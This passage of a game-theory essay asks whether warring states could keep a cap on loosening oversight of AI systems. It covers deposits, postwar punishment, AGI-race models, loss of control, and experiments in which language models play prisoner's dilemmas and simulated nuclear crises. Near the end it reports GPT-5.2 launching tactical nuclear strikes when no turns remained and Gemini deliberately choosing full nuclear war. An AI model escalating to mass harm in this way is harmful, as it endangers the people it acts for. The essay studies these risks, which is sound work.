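States could instead put something at risk in advance. In Deng (2014), *The security deposit for finitely repeated Prisoner's dilemma*, each player leaves a deposit with a trusted third party before the game. A player who defects loses the deposit, and both players then defect for the rest of the game. A player who never defects gets the deposit back, even if the opponent cheated. Deng sets the deposit at the difference between the best and worst payoffs, which is 5 in the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

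A smaller deposit is enough for the last month. Breaking the cap in that month gains a state at most 2, so if the deposit is worth more than 2, each state keeps to the cap whatever it expects the other to do. Backward induction then favours restraint, because a state that breaks the cap in month 11 loses its deposit and also gets 1 instead of 3 in month 12.

Deng allows the deposit to be refunded in stages as the riskier parts of an agreement pass. Staged refunds would not suit a cap, because the last month most needs protection. The deposit would also have to grow with the stakes. If a final offensive made the last month's payoffs six times as large, the deposit would have to be worth more than 12.

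A state that does not expect to collect its deposit has little reason to protect it. The losing faction in the earlier example had a 10% chance of victory and gained 12 by accepting the AI system's help. If it could collect the deposit only by winning, the deposit would have to be worth more than 120 to deter it, which is more than victory itself was worth.

The third party is the weakest part of the scheme in a war. It would have to keep the deposit out of reach of both armies, be willing to anger whichever state broke the cap, and know that a breach had occurred. A neutral country's central bank could hold gold or foreign currency, but states would probably have to deposit it before the war, because they have urgent uses for their money once they are fighting. Several neutral countries together might be harder to intimidate than one. But bankers cannot see whether an army has reduced its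 monitoring of an AI system, and if they wrongly found a breach, a state that had kept its word would lose its money. Like a reputation, a deposit would therefore protect a ban on AI systems firing weapons better than it would protect a rule about monitoring.

### Punishment after the war

A deposit is one way to make the end of a game depend on what came before. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, treat any repeated game as a series of rounds followed by an "end-game" of any form. Cooperation can survive if the end-game has more than one equilibrium and each player would lose enough by ending up in a bad one. This loss can be tiny compared with the payoffs of the whole game, because it only has to prevent a collapse at the very end. Threats within the game protect the earlier rounds. With the payoffs used here, a loss of more than 2 after the war would be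 enough.

In their view, whether a game has a fixed end matters less than whether this threat exists. Their example has no last round, and the discount factor falls gradually towards one half. Mutual cooperation pays 2 a round, mutual defection pays nothing, and a player who cooperates alone loses 3. At a discount factor of one half, cooperating for ever is worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ..., which adds up to 4. If defecting against a cooperator pays 5, nobody ever cooperates, however slowly the discount factor falls, but if it pays 4, cooperation is possible. Two wars with the same falling chance of another month could therefore have different results, depending on how much a state gains by breaking the cap.

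Most wars have an end-game of some kind, because people who can reward and punish survive the fighting. Allies can withdraw protection, and neutral states can refuse loans. The former enemy can demand harsher peace terms if its leaders are still in power, and courts can try officials who approved a forbidden concession. Investigators may be able to read software logs and question engineers after the war, so the threat of punishment could deter breaches that nobody would notice during the fighting.

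The punishment must be large enough to make up for the chance that it never comes. If a government has a 50% chance of surviving the war, and investigators have a 50% chance of discovering the breach, the penalty must be greater than 8 to outweigh a gain of 2. The penalty must also depend on whether the government kept the cap. A second trial for misusing AI will not deter a leader who expects to hang for starting the war, but the loss of a promised pardon might. And whoever is supposed to punish must still want to do so when the time comes. A neutral state that profits from trade with the guilty country may prefer to forgive it, as in the renegotiation problem. Courts have less to gain from forgiving, but they need someone to arrest the accused.

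No later penalty is large enough to restrain a leader who expects to die in defeat. In theory, there is still one way to restrain a side with no future. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) refined the 1985 result. Under its conditions, it can be enough for one player to have something at stake at the end, if that player can then reward or punish the other.

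Suppose only the winning state faces penalties after the war, and these penalties commit it to keeping the cap alone in the last month if the losing state has kept it until then. Over the last two months, the losing state gets 3 + 5 = 8 by waiting until the last month to break the cap and 5 + 1 = 6 by breaking it a month earlier. But the winning state would have to accept a last month in which only the losing state gets extra help from an AI system, which is the danger it wanted the cap to prevent.

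Postwar punishment also fails if the winner expects to be too powerful to punish. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, makes this point about civil wars, where a faction that gains power can use a single breach to eliminate its opponents or weaken them permanently, leaving nobody able to retaliate. A state that expects only to crush its enemy may still fear punishment by allies and neutral countries, but it has no reason to if it expects an AI system to help it gain lasting dominance over them as well.

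### Bargaining over the terms

Fearon argues that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce but can also make rivals bargain harder over its terms, an effect that models of enforcement leave out. In his model, two states must choose between two possible deals before they can start cooperating. Each state prefers a different deal, and both are worse off until one gives way. If they care a lot about the future, each has more reason to hold out, because the lasting benefits of its preferred deal count for more and another month of waiting matters less.

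In one of Fearon's examples, the states discount the future by 10% a year, and the gap between the two deals is a fifth of what each state loses every year without a deal. In the slowest equilibrium, they take a year on average to agree. By the same formula, they would take two years at a 5% discount rate and about ten weeks at 50%.

Fearon thinks this helps to explain the early Cold War arms race. Both superpowers expected to face each other for a long time, which should have made cooperation easier to sustain. But in 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States bargaining power that it should not give up for little in return. Compliance was also hard to check, but Fearon considers the bargaining problem a more important obstacle.

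Enemies could easily have the same kind of dispute over a cap on concessions. A state with a large army and few chips would favour a strict limit on computing power, while its enemy might prefer to ban AI systems from firing weapons. The patient governments best able to keep a cap could therefore spend much of a war arguing about it. A simple limit that both sides already recognise would shorten the argument. Fairly even terms would also help the cap last, since in Fearon's model the state with the worse deal is more tempted to break it.

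In the model, states agree faster when the benefits of cooperation will last only a short time. States near the end of a war might therefore settle the terms of a cap quickly but find the cap harder to keep. Fearon gives little weight to the problem of a known last round, because small changes to the game, such as the doubts that Kreps and colleagues studied, can remove it. He also expects states to avoid serious talks when they think no deal could be enforced. Enemies that don't negotiate about AI may therefore still see a benefit in a cap.

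## Models of an AI race with a decisive finish

In the games so far, a last round is dangerous because nobody can punish a breach after it. The end of an AI race might be worse, since the last round could also bring the biggest prize. Several recent models study this possibility in races to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can. These models describe states competing to build AI rather than enemies already at war. Still, a state that spends less on safety to move faster is making a choice much like loosening oversight, because it accepts more danger from its own AI in return for an advantage over its rival.

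### A race that could end in any round

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two countries that choose a pace of development in each round. A country at the baseline pace keeps up its work on reducing risk. A country that accelerates moves resources away from that work and becomes more likely to finish first. The game continues until one of them builds AGI.

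The values below are illustrative and do not come from the RAND report.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a round passes without AGI | Varies |
| A | Payoff for building AGI first | 100 |
| B | Payoff for the other country, which adopts AGI later | 20 |
| x | Chance that a country at the baseline pace finishes first when its rival accelerates (below 0.5) | 0.3 |
| c | Cost to each country if AGI arrives while either is accelerating | 5 |
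| C | Payoff to each from a round without AGI if both stay at baseline | 3 |
| D | Payoff to each from such a round if both accelerate | 1 |
| F | Payoff from such a round to a country that accelerates alone | 5 |
| E | Payoff from such a round to its slower rival | 1 or less |

The cost c covers misuse, loss of control over the AI and war between great powers. C, D, E and F are the returns from ordinary AI progress during the race.

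Countries that move at the same pace each have a 50% chance of finishing first. When one accelerates alone, its chance rises to 1 − x, so its expected prize rises by

G = (0.5 − x)(A − B) = 0.2 × 80 = 16.

If AGI were certain to arrive in the first round, the countries would only need to compare G with c. When G is larger, as it is here, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. When c is larger, each prefers the baseline pace as long as the other keeps to it.

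Now suppose that AGI may take many rounds and both countries follow a grim trigger, with acceleration as the punishment. On average p/(1 − p) rounds pass without AGI, so permanent restraint is worth

(A + B)/2 + Cp/(1 − p).

A country that breaks restraint faces two possibilities. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives at once, and the country's expected payoff is (A + B)/2 + G − c. With probability p it does not arrive, and the country gets F for this round. Both countries then accelerate until the end, which is worth (A + B)/2 − c + Dp/(1 − p). Weighting the two possibilities and comparing the total with permanent restraint gives the condition for restraint to hold:

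c + (C − D)p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)G + p(F − D).

The left side contains the danger that acceleration creates and the interim returns that both countries lose by racing each other. The right side contains the better chance of winning in this round and the short-lived gain from being the only one to accelerate. E does not appear because, as long as E is no larger than D, a country whose rival is accelerating does better by accelerating too.

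With the values in the table, the condition becomes 5 + 2p/(1 − p) > 16 − 12p. The next table shows what each choice is worth and adds a case in which the danger is four times as large.

| p | Restraint | Breaking it, c = 5 | Breaking it, c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 87.0 | 69.2 | 54.2 |
| 0.7 | 67.0 | 64.9 | 49.9 |
| 0.6 | 64.5 | 65.3 | 50.3 |
| 0.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| 0.1 | 60.3 | 69.9 | 54.9 |

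With the smaller danger, restraint holds at p = 0.9 and fails at p = 0.5, with the switch between 0.63 and 0.64. Countries that expect AGI in ten rounds can therefore restrain each other, but those that expect it in fewer than about 2.7 rounds cannot, as the last-round argument predicts. With the larger danger, restraint holds at every value of p.

### Why a shared danger can outweigh a near finish

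Unlike the threat of retaliation, the shared danger does not weaken as the end approaches. It comes with the prize, so both are more likely in the current round when the finish is near. If the danger outweighs the expected gain, being near the end doesn't help the country that accelerates.

A nearby finish can even make restraint easier. Suppose the danger is 20 and nobody punishes a country for accelerating in a single round. Accelerating then changes its payoff by

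(1 − p)(16 − 20) + p(5 − 3) = 6p − 4.

This is negative when p is below two thirds. When AGI is near, the danger alone is enough to deter the country. When AGI is far off, the country mostly expects to collect the extra interim return of 2 without AGI arriving, so only the threat of retaliation restrains it. In this model, a distant AGI therefore makes cooperation harder unless the countries can punish each other, whereas Abraham and colleagues list it among the things that make cooperation easier.

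Whether restraint unravels from a known date also depends on the size of the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that p stays constant, but note that it might change as knowledge builds up. Suppose p is 0.9 now, but both countries know it will fall to 0.5 when new data centres open next year. If the danger is 5, backward induction ends restraint today. If the danger is 20, restraint can continue after the data centres open. Each country then expects 63 from that point if both are still at baseline and 41 if both are racing, and the prospect of losing that difference deters racing in the earlier rounds too.

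A weakness of the model is that the full cost c falls on both countries as soon as one accelerates, and doesn't grow if the second joins in. A country whose rival is already racing can therefore race at no extra risk. That may not be true of two armies that each give more freedom to an untrusted AI system, since the second system could cause a catastrophe of its own. If the added danger were worth more than 16, a country should stay careful even after its rival had stopped. This would make it safer, but its threat of retaliation would no longer be believable.

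### Trust instead of retaliation

When the danger of racing is larger than the gain, each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race if it expects the other to race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this model describes a race to superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task.

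They argue that the dangers of a race to superintelligence grow with the advantage it offers. A race makes sense only if, as its supporters believe, superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which means improving very quickly and undermining nuclear deterrence. But a rival that believed this would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. An AI able to defeat the armies of great powers would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it, and very fast progress would leave them little time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

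In their numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. Racing alone is thus much worse for a state than mutual restraint, and a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will too.

Other payoffs require far more trust. In a single-round version of the RAND game, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than G/c. This threshold is 80% when the danger is 20 and falls to 16% only when the danger reaches 100. Calling the race a trust dilemma therefore doesn't settle whether the states trust each other enough to hold back. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the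 United States doesn't. If the United States considers a Chinese success at least as bad as losing control, it goes ahead.

They hope that inspections could provide the missing confidence, because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe take the opposite view of AI in general in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and colleagues. Vaynman and Volpe argue that military and civilian uses of AI often look identical, so inspectors would have to see a state's military and economic secrets.

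*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong essay from August 2026, works out how great the danger must be for restraint to make sense. It responds to two opponents of a treaty. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that each side would be too tempted to break out of an agreement near the end. Hunter Ash had argued that building AGI is the same act as using it as a weapon. A country that loses the race cannot retaliate, so restraint would make sense only if the chance of doom were well above 50%.

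The essay's model gives both sides 0 if neither builds superintelligence. If one wins the race and keeps control, it gains as much as the other loses. If the winner loses control, both get the doom payoff. A state that expects its rival to hold back should build only if the expected gain from winning exceeds the expected loss from doom. The threshold is a 50% chance of doom if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold the race is a stag hunt, and Ash's fear of being unable to retaliate does not change this, because neither side wants to break an agreement that it expects the other to keep.

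Just above the threshold, however, a state must be almost certain that its rival will hold back before it holds back too. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the required confidence is nearly 100% when the chance of doom is slightly over 10%, but only about 44% when the chance is 20%. The result also depends on who is judging the prize's value. A reader of the essay pointed out that for an individual decision-maker, building superintelligence quickly could mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age. Such a leader might accept a risk that the country as a whole would refuse.

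Others have reached similar conclusions less formally. Boris Babic and Brian Wong (2026) also compare the AI contest to a stag hunt in Fortune, where part of the reward is avoiding mistakes such as the reckless use of AI in a conflict. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state.

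### Wonder weapons and first strikes

A race can also turn violent before anyone wins it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the United States and China in a series of increasingly complicated games. In the simplest, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other. Later games add "wonder weapons" (powerful weapons that an AGI breakthrough might suddenly provide), then repeated play and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete.

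This view of repetition is more pessimistic than the one in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, where a long series of rounds can make restraint possible. The difference may come from the weapons. If any round could give one side the means to disarm the other, a longer contest brings more chances for both punishment and a decisive breakthrough. A state that fears its rival's breakthrough may also strike early, while it can still stop the rival. But when Root adds shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI, cooperation to stop the technology spreading becomes possible. The two RAND papers therefore agree on the main point, that a large enough shared danger can change the outcome.

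States that care about the danger may still deploy AGI too early. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states that can each deploy AGI at any moment, with the winner taking nearly everything. Each state fully counts its own loss from a catastrophe but ignores the equal loss to its rival, so both deploy earlier than would be best for the two together. In this model, inspections slow the race during development but make the endgame, when one side might break out, less stable. For a cap on concessions, this suggests that good monitoring in an ordinary month of a war does not guarantee restraint in the decisive month.

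The likelihood of a pre-emptive strike is disputed. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that no level of AI progress is an obvious trigger for an attack.

### Would losing the race mean conquest?

In all these models, the winner gets a prize large enough to tempt a state into taking risks. The political scientist James Fearon, whose work on bargaining appeared in the previous section, doubts that the prize would include power over a nuclear-armed rival. In his chapter in the 2025 collection, he argues that states could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after AGI is developed. If he is right, the loser would not necessarily be conquered, and the race may have no final round.

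Fearon starts from the point that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army first. This is why North Korea is fairly safe from invasion, although it has a tiny economy and less than a tenth of the population of the United States. The vast American advantage in weapons and wealth has not noticeably helped the United States make North Korea abandon its nuclear programme either. An AGI that produced enormous economic growth or better drones would add to the same kind of advantage.

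To escape nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would need to destroy its enemy's weapons in a first strike or stop them from reaching their targets. For a first strike, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons, and destroy them all at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, since nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligent system could give a leader a reliable estimate of the chance of success. The defender could make the task harder with decoys and random movements. Cyberattacks might disable the defender's command systems, but probably only temporarily, and the defender could disconnect the most important ones from outside networks.

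A perfect defence would be harder still. The other side could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or overwhelm the defences with decoys. It could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the country, as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon points out that Russia has already worked on a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because of its worries about American missile defence.

Nuclear weapons also change how wars between great powers end. In a conventional war, the stronger side can defeat the weaker one by force. Fearon compares a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can keep raising that risk, and it may accept more risk than its enemy if its survival is at stake. The side that lost the AI race could therefore still punish the winner, and so protect agreements made before AGI arrived.

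In terms of the RAND model, this argument raises B, the payoff for coming second. If B is 80 instead of 20, the expected gain from accelerating alone falls from 16 to 4. Restraint then holds at every value of p, even with the smaller danger of 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that the winner would necessarily gain a decisive advantage. They add that wanting to prevent a rival from dominating is as good a reason to cooperate as to race.

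Fearon allows for some exceptions. No defence would work against a state that could control the minds of enemy leaders, although he thinks such control unlikely. AGI could help a state seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or less vital territory from a country that has them. If AGI weakened today's nuclear forces, states might restore them through a costly and dangerous arms race. He takes no position on the danger from AI systems with aims of their own, which nuclear retaliation might not deter.

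Critics doubt that deterrence would hold. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead could grow once AI takes over AI research, until the leader can interfere with its rivals' projects and develop new weapons. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the threat of mutual destruction no longer deters a state that considers losing its sovereignty worse than being destroyed. The IAPS account largely leaves out the practical difficulties of a disarming strike, such as locating submarines, which faster research does not solve by itself. The Lowy argument is closer to Fearon's than it looks, because an AGI-armed enemy would be unwise to invade a state willing to risk destruction to avoid subjugation.

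What leaders believe may matter more than who is right. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection, notes that a leader who expects to fall hopelessly behind may attack even if the leader is wrong. Restraint is most likely to fail when leaders believe both that the winner will dominate and that they can control the AI. In the RAND model, these beliefs correspond to a large A − B and a small c. Katzke and Futerman argue that the two beliefs are hard to reconcile, but people can hold both.

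### When one side is already losing

The two sides have the same payoffs in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues and equal stakes in the August 2026 essay. The argument about defeat, however, concerns a war in which one side is ahead. Abraham and colleagues list unequal payoffs among the extensions that could change their results, and simple models with unequal payoffs are easy to work out.

Being behind does not in itself make a country more likely to break restraint. Suppose the country that is behind has a 20% chance of finishing first when both move at the same pace, and a 40% chance if it accelerates alone. The increase is the same 20 points as before, so the condition for restraint is unchanged. If accelerating would raise its chance only to 25%, perhaps because it lacks chips, its expected gain is 4 and it prefers to hold back even when the danger is only 5. If the leader could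 raise its own chance from 80% to 90% by accelerating, its expected gain would be 8, and it would end the agreement once p fell below about 0.41.

The result changes if losing is worse for one side. Suppose the danger is 20, a level at which restraint held for every value of p, but one country expects to be conquered if it comes second, which gives that outcome a payoff of −100. Its expected gain from accelerating alone rises from 16 to 40, and it breaks restraint whenever p is below 0.5. Its rival's payoffs are unchanged, so it would prefer restraint, but it will race too if it expects a race.

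A war also changes how good or bad it is for each side if nobody races. The August 2026 essay gives this outcome a value of 0 for both sides, which makes sense in peacetime but not for a country whose army is collapsing. Suppose again that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If defeat in the present war would be as bad as losing the AI race, the losing side should build superintelligence whenever the chance of doom is below 20%, twice the usual threshold. If defeat would be as bad as doom, it should build at any risk short of certainty. The winning side, if victory in the war is worth as much to it as winning the AI race, has no reason to build first, whatever the risk. The losing and even factions in the earlier example differ in the same way. The essay does find that the threshold stays the same when one side is likelier to finish the race first, but the sides in that case differ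 in speed rather than in how bad defeat would be.

Some work on AI agreements considers unequal rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes a capability gap in its model of two states deciding whether to race or pause. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and suggests that the United States threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, since both powers could then reach transformative AI at about the same time and keep the present balance of power. If that is right, a cap on concessions would be easiest to agree on while a war was still even.

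A state that is behind may also find it worthwhile to attack the leader's AI industry, even if it expects to lose its own in return. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for the opponent's queen in chess. But Mueller also describes a more patient course for China. Its leaders might let the United States reach AGI first, copy what they could and expect to use the technology better. A country that thinks this way values second place nearly as much as first, so it has little reason to race.

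## Controlled experiments with people and with language models

Theory does not settle how long restraint lasts before a known end. In the strict proof it never begins, but it can last for most of the game if players have small doubts about each other. Economists have studied the question for more than half a century by paying people to play the prisoner's dilemma. More recently, researchers have had language models play the same game and lead imaginary countries in a crisis where one side may be about to lose.

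### People who know when the game will end

In a typical experiment, two people play each other for money over a fixed number of rounds, which both know, and then each starts again with someone new. If people reasoned as the strict proof requires, they would all defect from the first round.

In classic experiments by Selten and Stoecker (1986) and by Andreoni and Miller (1993), cited in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (Guo, 2023), people cooperated and adjusted their choices to what the other player had done, but they cooperated less as the last round approached. The reputation theory of Kreps and colleagues predicts this pattern.

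Ismail also says that people generally cooperate more at the start of a longer game. Some people cooperate even in the last round, when nobody can punish them. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, puts the usual rate of last-round cooperation at 10% to 20%. If warring states behaved like these players, a two-month war would leave very little time for restraint, unlike a year-long war.

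Cooperation can break down earlier as players gain experience. Selten and Stoecker found that people learn to reason backwards from the end as they play more games. The payoffs used for the cap suggest why they might learn slowly. Suppose a player in a ten-round game expects the opponent to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth.

- Defecting in round ten as well earns 9 × 3 + 1 = 28.
- Defecting from round nine earns 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30.
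- Defecting from round eight earns 7 × 3 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 28.

The best plan is to defect one round before the opponent does. A player betrayed in round ten will therefore plan to defect in round nine in the next game, and their opponent in that game will learn to defect in round eight.

It is unclear how far cooperation falls as players gain experience. Because earlier evidence had not settled whether it falls at all, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, combined a meta-analysis of past experiments with a new one. They distinguish how cooperation forms at the start of a game from how it later unravels. Contrary to backward induction, they found that the game's parameters significantly affect how much people cooperate at first.

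Few leaders fight more than one major war, so they get much less practice than the people in these experiments and may behave more like first-time players, who defect late. But leaders can also learn from other people's wars, and a general staff that has studied how earlier limits collapsed may expect the next limit to collapse sooner.

### Fixed endings and random ones

Cooperation could fall because people get bored or lose trust after a few bad rounds, rather than because the end is approaching. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, addressed this by comparing games of fixed length with games that ended at random.

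Dal Bó's *Description of data and command files* shows that games of exactly two rounds were matched with games that had a one-half chance of continuing after each round, and games of exactly four rounds with games that had a three-quarters chance. Both games in a pair have the same average length, so players could expect about as much future play in one as in the other, but only those in the fixed games knew which round would be the last.

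Dal Bó found that the prospect of future rounds significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour, and that the effect closely matched the theory. This is good evidence that the probability of continuation affects restraint. It also suggests that a cap would be harder to maintain in a war with a ceasefire date than in an open-ended war that both sides expected to last just as long.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had each person play between 23 and 77 games with random endings. When the payoffs and the chance of another round ruled out cooperation as an equilibrium, people moved closer to the theory's prediction as they gained experience, cooperating less and less until they rarely did.

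People may fail to cooperate even when cooperation is an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation takes hold only when the discount factor is some way above the theoretical minimum, as did Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011). One likely reason is that players are unsure what the other will do. Suppose a state thinks its enemy is equally likely to follow a grim trigger or to break the cap every month. With the usual payoffs, the state should begin by holding the cap only if its discount factor is at least 0.6, compared with 0.5 if it were sure of the grim trigger. If the payoff for holding the cap while the enemy breaks it is −10 instead of 0, the minimum rises to about 0.87. A government with a discount factor of 0.855, which was patient enough to hold the cap in most of the earlier examples, would then break it.

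### Ten-round games with language models

Affonso gave 38 standard games to 25 language models from seven developers. One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the cap. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included this number. The prompt also used neutral labels for the options, such as J and F, so that a model could not simply react to a word like "defect".

The table shows how often some of the models cooperated across ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and several games about contributing to a shared fund or using a shared resource.

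| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 70.8% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 66.7% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 67.2% | 54.1% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 66.2% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

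Google's Gemini 3 Pro comes closest to the textbook account of a known last round. It cooperated in 33 of 61 games in round nine and in none of them in round ten. At the same point, the written reasoning of the Gemini 3 models shifted from words such as "trust" and "reputation" to words such as "defect". Gemini 3 Pro very rarely forgave an opponent that had defected, so its play before the last round looks a lot like a grim trigger strategy.

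Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 41 of 72 games (57%) in round ten, the last round, about as often as in round nine. The rate reflects its opponents' previous moves, since the model nearly always cooperated with an opponent that had just cooperated and almost never with one that had just defected. It probably played the last round much like any other. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, cooperated about half as often in round ten as in round nine.

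OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano defected from the start, whatever its opponent did. A known end made no difference because there was no cooperation to unravel, and no cap would ever begin with such a player on one side.

Affonso suggests that cooperation is a value in itself for the leading Claude models, but cannot rule out that they did not apply backward induction. In an older experiment, Guo had two copies of GPT-4 play five-round prisoner's dilemmas and explain their choices. In the first four rounds, concern for reputation was a motive in almost every decision to cooperate, and altruism in fewer than 20%. In the last round, the model sometimes cooperated because it mistakenly reasoned that defecting might provoke the other player to defect in the same round, although both players chose at the same time. Cooperation that depends on such a mistake could disappear in a more capable model.

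The choice of opponents is a bigger limitation of Affonso's results. Nine models, including Gemini 3 Pro and the two Claude models in the table, played only against scripts, such as tit-for-tat or constant defection, and only once for each game and script. Cooperation probably dropped sharply after round one because the models had then seen that some scripts defected. Because a script cannot defect in anticipation of a betrayal, these games cannot show whether two copies of Gemini 3 Pro, each expecting the other to defect in round ten, would stop cooperating earlier. Gemini 3 Flash played against other models as well as scripts, and it too cooperated moderately until a sharp drop in the last round.

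The results are also a poor guide to future models. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A year earlier, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had found in nearly 32,000 decisions that Google's models were ruthless and OpenAI's highly cooperative. A government that tested one version of a model and then installed the next could get one that behaves very differently.

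### Simulated nuclear crises

Abstract games have no real losing side. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested language models in a simulation closer to war. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once.

Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its enemy's next move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The two sides moved at the same time. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game.

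The models chose their actions from a list of 30. They saw only descriptions, while Payne used the numbers below to keep score.

| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight kinds of concession, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
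| 175 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward |
| 250 to 350 | Nuclear test, then a threat against the enemy's forces |
| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 | Nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland |
| 725 | Several tactical nuclear strikes, with a threat of strategic ones |
| 850 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Final warning before a strategic strike |
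| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. The other nine had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The median of GPT-5.2's highest action in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one.

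The numbers only rank the actions, so a peak of 900 is not five times as bad as a peak of 175. The ranking is also debatable, because it puts a threat against cities at 850, above actual nuclear strikes at 725. GPT-5.2 typically went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward when it had plenty of time, and went at least as far as threatening to destroy cities when it did not. These peaks were exceptional, and the average score of its actions rose only from 78 to 200.

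Only one model became far more aggressive when time was short. The other two, Claude and Gemini, were aggressive with or without a deadline. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both conditions, and the average actions of both Claude and Gemini changed by only a few points.

GPT-5.2's reasoning sometimes closely matched the last-round argument. In a winner-take-all contest over minerals that was set to end on turn 15, it wrote on that turn, "We are currently behind, and there is no future turn to recover." It then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

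### Two nuclear wars by accident

GPT-5.2 twice reached 1000, a full nuclear war, but did not choose it either time. Payne had added accidents to the game to represent technical failures and misunderstood orders. Whenever a model chose an action of 125 or above, the game had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. The chance depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the side whose action was replaced knew that it was an accident.

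In one game GPT-5.2 chose the final warning at 950, and an accident raised that choice one step to full nuclear war. In the other it chose several tactical strikes at 725, which it had described as controlled and limited to military targets, and an accident raised that choice three steps. Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose full nuclear war.

Only one of the three nuclear wars came near a deadline, when GPT-5.2 launched tactical strikes on turn 19 of a 20-turn game. GPT-5.2 gave its final warning on turn 5 and Gemini attacked on turn 4, both in a scenario with a 15-turn limit. Each side was told in that scenario's prompt that the enemy might launch a nuclear attack within hours and that whoever struck first would probably survive. These two decisions look more like pre-emption than a last-round gamble.

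The accidents matter for a cap on concessions because a state that goes most of the way to an extreme measure has less room for error. An army that gives an AI system authority over some weapons in the last weeks of a war may intend a limited step, but a fault or a misunderstood order could take it further.

### Deadlines or frightening scenarios?

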